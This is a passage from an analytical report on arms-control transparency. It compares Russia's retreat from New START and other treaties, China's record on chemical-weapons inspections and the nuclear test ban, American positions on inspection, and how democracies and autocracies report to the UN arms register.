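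The argument is weaker for submarine bases and missile fields that Ukraine was not attacking, and it hardly applies to the twice-yearly totals. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, one warhead below the treaty limit. The United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers in March 2023. These totals would not help anyone target a drone attack, and they show no Russian inferiority to hide. Bugos (2023) notes in *Russia Suspends New START* that an American government report of January 2023 also found no strategic imbalance between the two countries.

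Leverage explains the broader refusal better. Putin's conditions for returning to New START were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the suspension as an attempt to gain concessions over Ukraine by threatening an arms race that an economically weaker Russia could not win. On this reading, the weakness that matters is in the war and the economy, and Russia withheld the information so that it could demand concessions for providing it again.

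Russia gave up New START's monitoring but promised to keep to the treaty's limits and to go on announcing missile launches under an older agreement. The Pentagon saw no change in how Russia deployed its strategic forces, according to Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for at least another year after the treaty expired. In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry describes this offer without mentioning inspections and complains that Washington never formally replied. Kommersant reports in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China.

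New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Shenzhen summit in November produced only a promise of dialogue.

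### The American share

The United States helped end most of these treaties. In 2002 it left the treaty limiting missile defences, a withdrawal Moscow still cites as a reason for distrust. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. It never ratified the updated CFE Treaty, and it left Open Skies before Russia did. After Russia suspended New START, the United States withheld its twice-yearly data in March 2023 and its notifications in June, hoping to bring Russia back to the treaty.

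The nuclear test ban treaty is the clearest case of Russia imitating the United States. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, while the United States signed but never ratified it. In October 2023 the Russian parliament voted to revoke its ratification, and the speaker of the lower house cited the American failure to ratify as justification, according to CounterVortex's *Russia withdraws from Conventional Forces Treaty*. Russia remained a signatory and said its monitoring stations would keep working, so it matched the American legal position without hiding anything new. The United States has since attacked the treaty's verification. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an American official repeated a contested charge that Russia had tested in secret, at an event whose announcement called the treaty "unverifiable".

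In *No Losers*, Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Perkovich links cheating to both weakness and form of government. A state may cheat because the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and it may find cheating less risky if it has no free press or opposition to expose it. The difference in government would explain why Russia and the United States damaged the treaties in different ways, but not why both damaged them.

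The United States and Russia also withheld information differently. In May 2023 the United States published its nuclear totals "in the interest of transparency", while still refusing to send them to Moscow as a treaty obligation. Russia published nothing. This is modest evidence for the regime explanation, although the United States had more allies to reassure and so more to gain from publishing.

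### What Russians may not know about their army

On 28 May 2015 Putin made the deaths of soldiers in peacetime "special operations" a state secret. Previously only wartime deaths were secret, according to Reuters' *Putin classifies information on deaths of Russian troops in peacetime* (2015). Russia was denying that its troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainian army already knew they were there, so the decree mainly kept the deaths from the Russian public. It also protected Moscow's denials abroad, and casualty figures can show an enemy how badly it has hurt a unit. But the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Russia’s Supreme Court allows Putin to hide Russian military losses in Ukraine* reports that the government pressured families to keep quiet about individual deaths. It would have had less reason to do so if its main concern had been an enemy's use of the figures.

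Lawyers, journalists and a regional politician were still able to challenge the decree in court, arguing that both Putin and his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, had exceeded their powers in such matters. The Supreme Court finally rejected their case that November. In 2021 the Federal Security Service, the main domestic security agency, listed military subjects that were not state secrets, but anyone who told foreigners about them could be labelled a "foreign agent". The list included morale in the armed forces, according to AP (2021). Soldiers' Mothers of St Petersburg, a group founded in the 1990s, responded that neither the state nor society needed its work any more, RFE/RL reported.

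The list in force from December 2022 had 60 points. They included crimes by soldiers and forecasts of Russia's military situation (The Moscow Times, 2022). An enemy could use some of this, especially news about morale or mobilisation, but would gain much less from learning that a Russian officer had committed a crime. Russia's form of government explains these rules better than it explains the retreat from the treaties, because the rules restrict what Russians can find out and discuss as much as what a foreign army can learn.

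A newer decree is harder to classify. *Навіщо Путін це робить* (October 2026), an opinion column from Ukraine's Channel 24, reported that Putin had closed off data on Russia's oil refineries and argued that he was hiding failures from the population. But the decree may also have a military purpose, because Ukraine attacks the refineries and could use output figures to judge how well the attacks are working.

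### The open 1990s

Russia was at its weakest in the 1990s, when its economy had collapsed and its army was struggling in Chechnya. It was also more open to foreign inspectors than ever before. It accepted CFE inspections of its army and American inspections of its nuclear missiles, and it signed the Open Skies Treaty. It became more closed as it recovered, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weakness by itself made states secretive.

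The regime explanation fits this contrast better, because Russian politics were much freer under Yeltsin than under Putin. But relations with the West were also better under Yeltsin. In 2023 Putin said that the 1991 treaty, the first to cut long-range nuclear weapons, belonged to a time of growing trust, and that Russia and the United States had later stopped calling each other enemies. A weak Russia also wanted Western money and goodwill, and inspections gave it information it could not easily get from its own satellites. As with China's laboratory visits in the 1980s, weakness did not rule out foreign inspectors while relations were good.

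The years from 2011 to 2020 help to separate the effects of repression from those of hostility. Growing repression at home did not at first make Russia unwilling to let Americans inspect its nuclear forces. Putin's government was already authoritarian, but it admitted American inspectors until the pandemic interrupted their visits, even after the seizure of Crimea and the first Western sanctions. In February 2021 Russia agreed to extend New START for five years, and that September its security service drew up the list of subjects that Russians should not discuss with foreigners.

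The break came in 2022, when the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. That timing favours conflict over the form of government as the explanation. Defenders of the regime explanation can answer that a freer Russia might never have invaded Ukraine, and that nobody in Moscow could punish Putin for ending the inspections. The lower house approved the exit from Open Skies unanimously, and the law suspending New START left any return to the president alone. These points are good evidence that authoritarian rule helped cause the war and made it easier for Putin to act, but they do not show that he feared what the inspectors would see.

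The strongest evidence for the weakness explanation is the order of events. Russia closed its conventional forces, which were inferior to NATO's, to outside scrutiny 15 years before it closed its nuclear forces, which were not. Weakness can explain the second step only if it includes Russia's difficulties in Ukraine, but the explanation then depends on the war rather than on the forces Russia was hiding.

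If the fighting in Ukraine ends while Putin or a similar ruler is in power, the explanations predict different behavior. A government that refused inspectors because of the war, or to gain leverage, should be willing to admit them again, as it did before 2020, if offered enough in return. One that now depends on secrecy at home should keep offering limits on warheads without inspections, as Putin did in 2025.

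## China under the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties

China was letting foreign inspectors into its chemical plants while Russia was shutting them out. By March 2025, China had hosted 710 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a page from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. These inspections are the strongest evidence against the claim that authoritarian China refuses foreign inspectors on principle. Its record on nuclear testing is more mixed. China signed the test ban treaty in 1996 and built monitoring stations for it but has never ratified it, and in February 2026 the United States accused China of testing in secret.

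### How inspectors check the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Compliance is difficult to check because some of the chemicals used in weapons are also used to make pesticides, textiles and medicines. Each government therefore has to declare its relevant plants and chemicals every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then sends inspectors to check the declarations.

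The convention lists the most dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses. Governments must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Routine inspections cover declared military sites as well as factories, as WFUNA's *OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

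A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in that state, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The inspected state may use managed access to limit what inspectors see and protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It can cover equipment or put papers away, for example, but it still has to satisfy the inspectors that it is complying. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so China's willingness to accept one is untested.

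### Inspectors in China's chemical plants

China has the world's largest chemical industry. In 2023 it declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough to inspect, about 28 per cent of the world total, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). By the end of 2024, China had hosted 508 inspections of civilian industrial sites, more than any other country, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025).

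In June 2019, OPCW inspectors also made a technical visit to a small military laboratory at the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of China's Academy of Military Sciences. The visit shows that China's government can tolerate foreigners near its armed forces, though this was a single declared facility and the Chinese knew what the visitors had come to see.

Inspections place a light burden on any one plant. China's figures imply about 20 industrial inspections a year in 2023 and 2024. At that pace, visiting all 1,390 sites once would take about 70 years. China has 28 per cent of the world's sites but receives only about 8 per cent of the 241 such inspections the OPCW has usually planned each year. One reason is that the convention requires the OPCW to spread inspections fairly among countries.

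China wants inspections of ordinary chemical plants spread across more countries. In a position paper, China (2023) noted a forecast that the number of countries with such plants still to be inspected would soon fall from 50 to 30, which would concentrate inspections on those 30. It suggested treating plants as uninspected again after a certain number of years, so that more inspectors would return to other countries. It also asked for fewer visits to plants handling certain flame retardants. China complained about cost, disruption and unequal treatment, but did not argue that inspectors were spies or that they should not be in China.

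China has also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since the convention restricts members' trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. Staying out would have been expensive for China, which has the world's largest chemical industry.

### American doubts about Chinese laboratories

China says that every inspection has confirmed its compliance. The Statesman quotes an American assessment that Washington "cannot certify" Chinese compliance because of research on toxins and on pharmaceutical-based agents, drugs that could be used to incapacitate or kill. That assessment expresses doubt but does not find that China has broken the convention. The Washington Times (2025) described a later State Department report as saying that China appeared to be violating it.

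China's answer does not really address this charge. Routine inspections check declared sites, mostly factories, but research on a toxin may need only small amounts in an undeclared laboratory. A state could pass hundreds of factory inspections and still run an illegal programme elsewhere. A challenge inspection would be a better check, but a government that requested one might have to reveal how it got its information and could expect a similar request in return.

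China has been less willing to talk to Washington directly. An American official told The Washington Times (2024) that China had postponed the two countries' regular talks on chemical and biological weapons since 2020. China has also tried to limit what the OPCW does with its findings. In June 2018 it voted against a decision on the use of chemical weapons, and it opposes the OPCW team that investigates who used them in Syria. It then voted against the organisation's budget five years in a row because it funded that team. China accepts inspectors checking declarations but is much less comfortable with them assigning blame, even when another government is accused.

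### The weapons Japan left behind

Many of the inspections in China concerned Japanese chemical weapons, not Chinese ones. The Japanese army buried or abandoned large numbers of them there before its defeat in 1945. They have been found at more than 120 places and, according to the Chinese government, have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. The convention requires Japan to destroy them and pay for the work.

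China agreed to have the weapons destroyed on its own territory, which meant admitting Japanese crews as well as international inspectors. By the end of March 2023 the crews had destroyed 65,903 items, and another 32,300 were waiting in storage. Japan has missed four deadlines. In November 2025 Japan reported spending 6.8 per cent less on the project that year, and China complained, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). In May 2026 shells ruptured and contaminated two Japanese workers' arms with toxic agents, according to a news digest by the Indian defence institute IDSA (2026).

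By April 2023 the OPCW had inspected these sites and operations 146 times, and China wants it to strengthen its supervision. This is unsurprising, because the inspectors are documenting Japan's failures and its abandoned shells contain no Chinese secrets. These visits made up almost a quarter of all OPCW inspections in China at the time, so the total overstates how much scrutiny of its own activities China has accepted. They do confirm that the government doesn't object to foreigners digging on its soil when it has something to gain.

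### The test ban's sensors and inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors and shares the data with member governments.

| Type of sensor | Stations planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shaking of the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases |
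| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |

With 16 laboratories, the complete network will have 337 facilities, of which 307 are certified and running, according to CTBTO (2026).

Sensors can detect an explosion, but a small chemical blast may look much like a small nuclear one. The test ban treaty therefore also provides for on-site inspection. Inspectors could fly over the area, measure aftershocks, sample the air for radioactive gases and, with further permission, drill for radioactive debris. No inspections can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors in the mid-1990s. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of China, the United States and Russia, which ratified the treaty but later withdrew its ratification.

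### What China wanted in the test ban talks

China argued over the inspection rules for the nuclear test ban from the start of the talks in 1994 until just before they ended. The fullest account is *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

One dispute was over what evidence a government could use to request an inspection. The United States wanted to use anything it had, including spy satellite pictures, while China wanted to allow only data from the treaty's own sensors. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, accused Washington of appointing itself "world police", and China called national intelligence "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". China had some grounds for complaint, because in 1993 the United States had accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons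 to Iran, and a search of the ship found none.

China proposed that the treaty organisation have its own internationally funded satellites, along with about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Only Pakistan supported the satellites, because other delegations thought they would cost too much. A cynical reading is that China proposed an unaffordable system to slow the talks while it finished testing. But the proposal also fits a state with poor satellites of its own, because an international system would have given China the kind of images the United States already had.

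China gave way on most of this. Under the final text, governments can use satellite data and other national information if they obtain it in accordance with international law. The negotiators understood this condition to exclude spying.

The other dispute was over how many votes were needed to approve an inspection. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes. China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it, so it wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, and said it would not sign otherwise. The United States had publicly opposed reopening the text but eventually agreed to reopen it, and the two countries settled on 30 votes.

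China risked the test ban treaty over four extra votes, a much stricter position than it had taken on chemical weapons. It had accepted that a challenge inspection under the chemical convention would proceed unless three-quarters of the council objected, but it insisted that no nuclear test inspection should proceed without 30 votes in favour. The Communist Party governed China throughout, and the two treaties were only a few years apart. The difference was the site that inspectors might visit. A suspected nuclear test would probably take them to Lop Nur, the desert site where China had developed its nuclear weapons.

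The elected governments of India and Israel argued, as China and Pakistan did, that inspections should be a rare last resort. Israel feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its reactor at Dimona, so it wanted each inspection to require a two-thirds vote and the right to keep inspectors out of sensitive places. All four countries had, or could soon build, small nuclear forces, which explains their shared position better than their forms of government do.

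A Stanford University report, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, confirms that China resisted the possible abuse of inspections. It attributes China's decision to sign to its wish for a peaceful setting for economic development and its belief that it already had an effective nuclear force. By this account, China accepted the treaty once it thought the remaining risk was tolerable.

### Chinese stations and the missing ratification

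China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, but progress was slow. No Chinese station sent data to Vienna until about 2013, and the CTBTO certified the first one in December 2016. The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* now lists six of the 12 facilities as certified, four as installed but not certified, one as under construction and one as planned. Global Times (2025) reported that the head of the CTBTO visited China in October 2025 and attended a ceremony to begin certifying two more stations.

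In 2020 the United States accused China of blocking data from its certified stations. The data had stopped in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. According to a CTBTO spokeswoman cited in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*, the interruption began after testing and certification ended and lasted until the organisation and the Chinese station operators had agreed on contracts for running the stations. She said there had been almost no interruptions since. The United States acknowledged in its report that there were "more plausible explanations" than a secret test, according to The Washington Times (2020).

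So the gap is poor evidence of cheating, but it does show that the data depend on Chinese cooperation. Chinese operators run the stations, and data from the two main seismic stations pass through a national centre in Beijing on their way to Vienna, as CTBTO (2017) describes. Interrupting the data is easier than expelling an inspector and attracts less attention. However, the network does not rely on Chinese stations alone, because stations in neighbouring countries also detect tremors from western China.

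China's failure to ratify the test ban treaty is harder to excuse than America's. Chinese leaders, unlike an American president, face no legislature likely to refuse them, so the delay is their own choice. In 2017 China's foreign ministry promised to "do its utmost" to achieve ratification, but China has still not ratified. One plausible reason is that it is waiting for the United States, since the treaty cannot take effect without American ratification. Waiting also keeps inspectors away from China's test site at Lop Nur and leaves China free to test again if the Americans do.

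### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026). China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own testing. In October 2025, President Trump had announced plans to resume American tests.

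Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the event as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded it. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, Yeaw said the signal matched a single explosion and was inconsistent with an earthquake or mining.

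The CTBTO first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. It later added that its sensors had picked up two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The two statements are compatible because the network can reliably identify tests equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The CTBTO therefore could not tell what had caused them.

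| Who examined the event | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Seismic data and possibly secret intelligence | A nuclear test |
| CTBTO | Its sensor network | Two tiny events of unknown cause |
| NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation | Seismic data | Features that fit an explosion but also some earthquakes |
| Rodgers and Bermudez | Satellite pictures from March and June 2020 | No significant change at the tunnels they examined |

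In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible mark. When PISM examined the allegation in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, no other government had confirmed it.

Decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity, could explain why the evidence is so thin. In a 2012 study that Liang cites, the US National Academies of Sciences estimated that a cavity in hard rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A test of 400 tonnes would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes, far below the size the monitoring network can reliably identify. But the Academies also warned that a government planning such a test could not be sure how well the cavity would work. The public evidence does not settle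 whether China tested. If it did, it broke a promise as well as hiding the test, and it had more to learn from testing than the United States, which had already carried out 1,054 tests.

An inspection might still settle the question. Radioactive gases and aftershocks disappear, but underground cavities and radioactive debris remain. American officials have called the treaty unverifiable, and sensors alone are indeed not enough for very small tests. The treaty provides for inspections to address this, but they cannot take place until both countries ratify it, and neither has.

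### The United States under similar treaties

American reluctance to admit inspectors also goes back to the chemical weapons talks. In 1984 Vice President George Bush proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the chemical treaty. When Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would agree, American intelligence agencies and arms control officials disagreed over the plan, and in July 1991 the United States proposed a much weaker one. Most of its allies were unhappy with the new proposal, while China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved. The final rules, which included managed access, came from an Australian compromise that used British ideas.

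Congress then added its own limits in the 1998 law that implemented the convention. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, which makes it harder for the OPCW to have an independent laboratory check a suspicious result. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets. The Senate had already voted down the test ban treaty in 1999, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* notes that the Trump administration has opposed the treaty.

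The United States let international inspectors watch as it destroyed its huge stockpile of chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. This was much more intrusive than an inspection of a paint factory. But it has also refused inspection arrangements when it thought its laboratories and companies had too much to lose. Because the United States is a strong democracy, these refusals show that a state need not be weak or authoritarian to refuse inspection.

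Strength helps explain which methods each country preferred. The United States had the best satellites and many allies, so it wanted to use its own intelligence and make inspections easy to approve. China had neither advantage, and wanted to use international sensors and require many votes to approve an inspection. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encouraged talks on "possible legally binding" measures to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, though such an offer carries little risk if other countries seem likely to block it.

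### When China lets inspectors in

| Arrangement | Who monitors | Military secrets nearby | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry inspections | OPCW | Usually few | Hosts them and asks for a lighter burden |
| Destruction of Japan's weapons | OPCW | Few | Wants more supervision |
| Test ban sensors | Chinese operators, for the CTBTO | Few | Accepted, but slow to complete |
| Test ban inspections | CTBTO | Many | Signed after winning a higher vote, but has not ratified |

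China has been most cooperative when every member has the same duties, an international body chooses and employs the inspectors, managed access rules protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, and the sites contain few military secrets. The last condition seems to matter most. The chemical and test ban treaties both met the first three conditions, but China fought much harder over inspections that might reach its nuclear test site.

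Equal duties and an international inspectorate still matter to China. It objects to discrimination in almost every statement on inspections, and it preferred international satellites to American ones. The importance of managed access is harder to judge, because every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has it and no challenge inspection has tested it in China. These conditions are not always necessary, since China let Americans into its nuclear weapons laboratories while relations were good.

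China's acceptance of chemical inspections shows that its authoritarian government does not refuse foreign inspectors in general. It is weaker evidence about regime security, because an inspector who measures tanks of solvent learns nothing about how Xi Jinping is protected or which generals are loyal. The weakness explanation also has to be narrower, since China joined the chemical convention in 1997 even though it was far weaker than the United States. Its weakness made it guard the places where a rival could learn about its weapons, which do not include most chemical plants.

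Reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites would be a harder test. Rodgers and Bermudez recommend them for Lop Nur, Nevada and Russia's site at Novaya Zemlya. American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the alleged nuclear test, and CNN reported in October that the Trump administration had discussed such visits with China. CNN also reported that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to Arms Control Today. Although the visits would be equal, China would be admitting inspectors from its main rival to a site full of military secrets. If it agreed while relations were still poor, it would be accepting far more intrusive inspections than it ever has at its chemical plants.

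## Which governments report their arms and military spending

China, Russia and the other countries examined so far are a few large military powers, each with its own rivals and allies. A wider comparison is possible because the United Nations asks every member government for two reports a year, one on its trade in major weapons and one on its military spending. Neither report covers warhead totals or involves inspectors, so they show only which governments are willing to offer an undemanding kind of transparency.

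### What the UN asks for

The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq had amassed weapons through the 1980s and used them to invade Kuwait. Governments are supposed to report by 31 May each year how many weapons they exported and imported in the previous calendar year. The Register covers seven categories: tanks, other armoured vehicles, large guns, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Since 2003 governments have also been able to report small arms. The UN only invites them to add which weapons their forces already hold and which they bought from their own factories.

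Reporting is voluntary. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 175 states have reported at least once, and the register captures about 90 per cent of the world's arms trade because the biggest exporters report fairly regularly. An importer that does not report therefore hides little if the seller reports the same deal.

The UN Report on Military Expenditures, which the General Assembly set up in 1980, is also voluntary. Governments can give a single total or divide their spending among personnel, operations, procurement and research. Most already publish their military spending at home. *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman) reports that SIPRI found official military budgets for 147 of the 168 states it examined for 2019, but that only 43 states sent the UN a report for that year. A missing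 report is therefore poor evidence that a government is hiding its budget.

### Why so many governments stopped reporting

| Year in which governments reported | Arms register | Military spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 (arms) and 2002 (spending) | 124 | 81, the highest ever |
| 2019 | 43 | 30 |
| 2020 | 39 | 43 |
| 2023 | 74 | 63 |
| 2024 | 65 | 57 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from UNODA. Other counts differ slightly because some governments report late and the UN's online records have gaps.

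Most of the fall in reporting to the arms register came from governments with nothing to declare. A state that has neither bought nor sold major weapons can submit a "nil return". *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) reports that nil returns made up 59 per cent of submissions in 2000–2003 but only 10 per cent of those for 2020. Applied to the 124 reports sent in 2001 and the 41 sent in 2021, those shares imply that nil returns fell from about 73 to 4, while reports of actual trade fell from about 51 to 37. Nil returns would then account for more than four-fifths of the decline. Many of these governments had been announcing for years that they were buying nothing, which makes it less likely that they stopped reporting to hide weakness.

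The burden of paperwork better explains the decline in reporting. UN expert groups have blamed staff shortages, too many reporting duties and doubts about whether the exercise is useful, as well as security concerns. The UN has struggled to find out more. Only 17 governments answered its questionnaire about why they did not report to the register, and 13 answered a similar one about spending. UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) again encourages governments that send no spending data to explain why.

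The recovery in 2023 also suggests that some states fail to report for administrative reasons. It followed a special effort by UNODA to encourage reporting, and most of the new reports to the register came from the Americas, where ten more states reported. These countries had not all become stronger or more democratic within a year. Even the United States failed to report on time in 2022 because of staffing problems, according to an American official cited in Wezeman and Wezeman's later survey.

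A legal duty to report helps, but many states still do not comply. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapons exports, must file an annual report very similar to the register's. For 2019, 56 states reported under the treaty and 39 to the register, although the treaty reporters could have sent the UN a copy. South Korea, for example, reported under the treaty but not to the register. But the share of treaty members that file the compulsory report fell from 77 per cent for 2019 to 68 per cent for 2024, according to SIPRI (2026). SIPRI also sees a growing reluctance to accept transparency measures that might help an adversary, so fear of exposure may be adding to the older problem of paperwork.

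Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, have increased. Members are asked to report each year on matters such as biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories. They sent 17 reports in 1987, 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). Governments have therefore not turned against reporting in general, but these worldwide totals do not show whether democracies or militarily strong states account for the increase.

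### Do democracies report more?

Political scientists have used the arms register to test whether democracies are more open. James Lebovic studied the reports for 1992–2001 in *Democracies and Transparency* (2006). In *From the United Nations Arms Register to an Arms Trade Treaty* (2008), Carneiro counted how many of the 15 possible reports each state had sent for 1992–2006 and sorted the states by their Freedom House ratings.

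| Carneiro's group | States | Average number of reports, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Established democracies | 36 | 12.8 |
| Newly established democracies | 47 | 9.9 |
| Non-democracies | 106 | 5.7 |

The average established democracy reported in about 85 per cent of years, and the average non-democracy in 38 per cent. These raw averages do not account for military strength, wealth, alliances or threats. Established democracies are usually richer and better staffed, and many are allies of the United States.

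The grouping of countries is also questionable. India counts as a newly established democracy, although it held its first general election in 1951–52, and Ukraine counts as a non-democracy. Carneiro calls autocracies that report regularly "false positives", because they may do so for business reasons or under foreign influence. But democracies may report for the same reasons, and discounting only the autocracies' reports would make the theory very hard to refute.

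Carneiro's figures for the 20 largest arms importers offer a rough way to control for military strength, since these states all buy a lot of weapons. They averaged 8.7 reports. Carneiro takes this as a sign that non-democracies report more if they are major importers, but eight of the 20 were established or new democracies. If those eight reported as often as others in their groups, the remaining 12 averaged only about 6.5 reports, not much more than non-democracies in general. That would leave a wide gap between democracies and autocracies even among big buyers.

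Some of the biggest arms buyers fit this pattern. Saudi Arabia has never reported to the register, Egypt has reported once and Qatar three times. Israel is in the same dangerous region, yet it was among the large exporters that reported for 2018. It may report partly because it sells weapons and wants to look like a responsible supplier, a motive that countries that mostly buy weapons don't have.

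Pakistan's reporting changed in the opposite direction from the one the regime explanation predicts. It reported every year from 1992 to 2006, including under General Pervez Musharraf, who took power in a coup. Its last report was for 2015, when it had an elected government. The army remained powerful throughout, however, so the change to elected government was only partial.

Russia reported under both Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin, missing only the report for 2011 until it failed to submit one for 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. It kept reporting for two decades as repression grew. According to the transcript of a later UN meeting, Russia objected to widening the register because, it said, some states had used it for other purposes, such as defining arms embargoes. A country under heavy sanctions has a practical reason to object on those grounds, whatever its form of government.

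Geography also complicates the comparison. Of the 70 states that Wezeman and Wezeman counted as reporting to the register in 2023, 37 were in Europe, 15 in the Americas, nine in Asia and Oceania, seven in Africa and only two in the Middle East. European governments are mostly democratic, but nearly all of them also belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members have agreed to exchange the same arms trade figures. Once officials have compiled the figures for the OSCE, submitting them to the register takes little extra work.

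### India and the Asian white papers

Counting reports treats a one-line return as equal to a detailed one. Kiselycznyk and Saunders instead compared the content of Asia-Pacific defence white papers, grading each category on a four-level scale and drawing on work by the Korean defence expert Choi Kang. China scored about the same as India and well below Japan and South Korea.

Japan and South Korea fit the weakness explanation poorly. Both had smaller forces than China and hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons, yet they revealed more than China did. American protection may explain their openness, as it may for Britain and France.

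India does not fit the regime explanation well. If elections alone made a government open about its forces, India's paper should have resembled Japan's more than China's, but it was only about as open as China's. India was also weaker than China, had fought wars with both China and Pakistan, and had no ally bound to defend it. Democracy may have made India more open while danger made it less so. If so, India's result is compatible with both explanations, and the main puzzle is why China, the stronger of the two, was no more open.

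India's score may also be too low. Kiselycznyk and Saunders graded only the white papers, a limitation they acknowledged, and a country with an active parliament and public auditors publishes a good deal elsewhere. This limitation probably does not explain the whole result, because India also withholds information in other settings. When it reported its arms trade for 2019, it left out the weapons its forces held and those it bought from its own factories, as did China, Russia and France.

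India has been more open about its spending. Of the five countries with the largest military budgets in 2022, it was the only one to send the UN a spending report. China had last reported for 2021, Russia for 2020 and the United States for 2015, while Saudi Arabia had never reported. Democracy might affect openness about spending more than openness about weapons, because elected legislatures have to vote on budgets. But UN reporting is a poor measure of openness about spending, since the United States publishes one of the world's most detailed military budgets and does not submit it to the UN.

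### Who reports the revealing parts

A rival can learn little from a government's list of imported tanks that the seller has not already disclosed. It can learn more from a list of everything the army owns, which far fewer governments provide. Of the 70 reports to the register for 2022, only 12 included military holdings and only four included purchases from domestic factories.

Eighteen governments reported their holdings for 2018, but only 12 described the weapons instead of just giving a number for each category. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman, 2020) lists the 12 as Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Sweden. All of them had elected governments, which is better evidence for the regime explanation than the number of reports, because these governments gave details that a foreign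 army could use. Lithuania's report is especially strong evidence because the country has a tiny army and borders both Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

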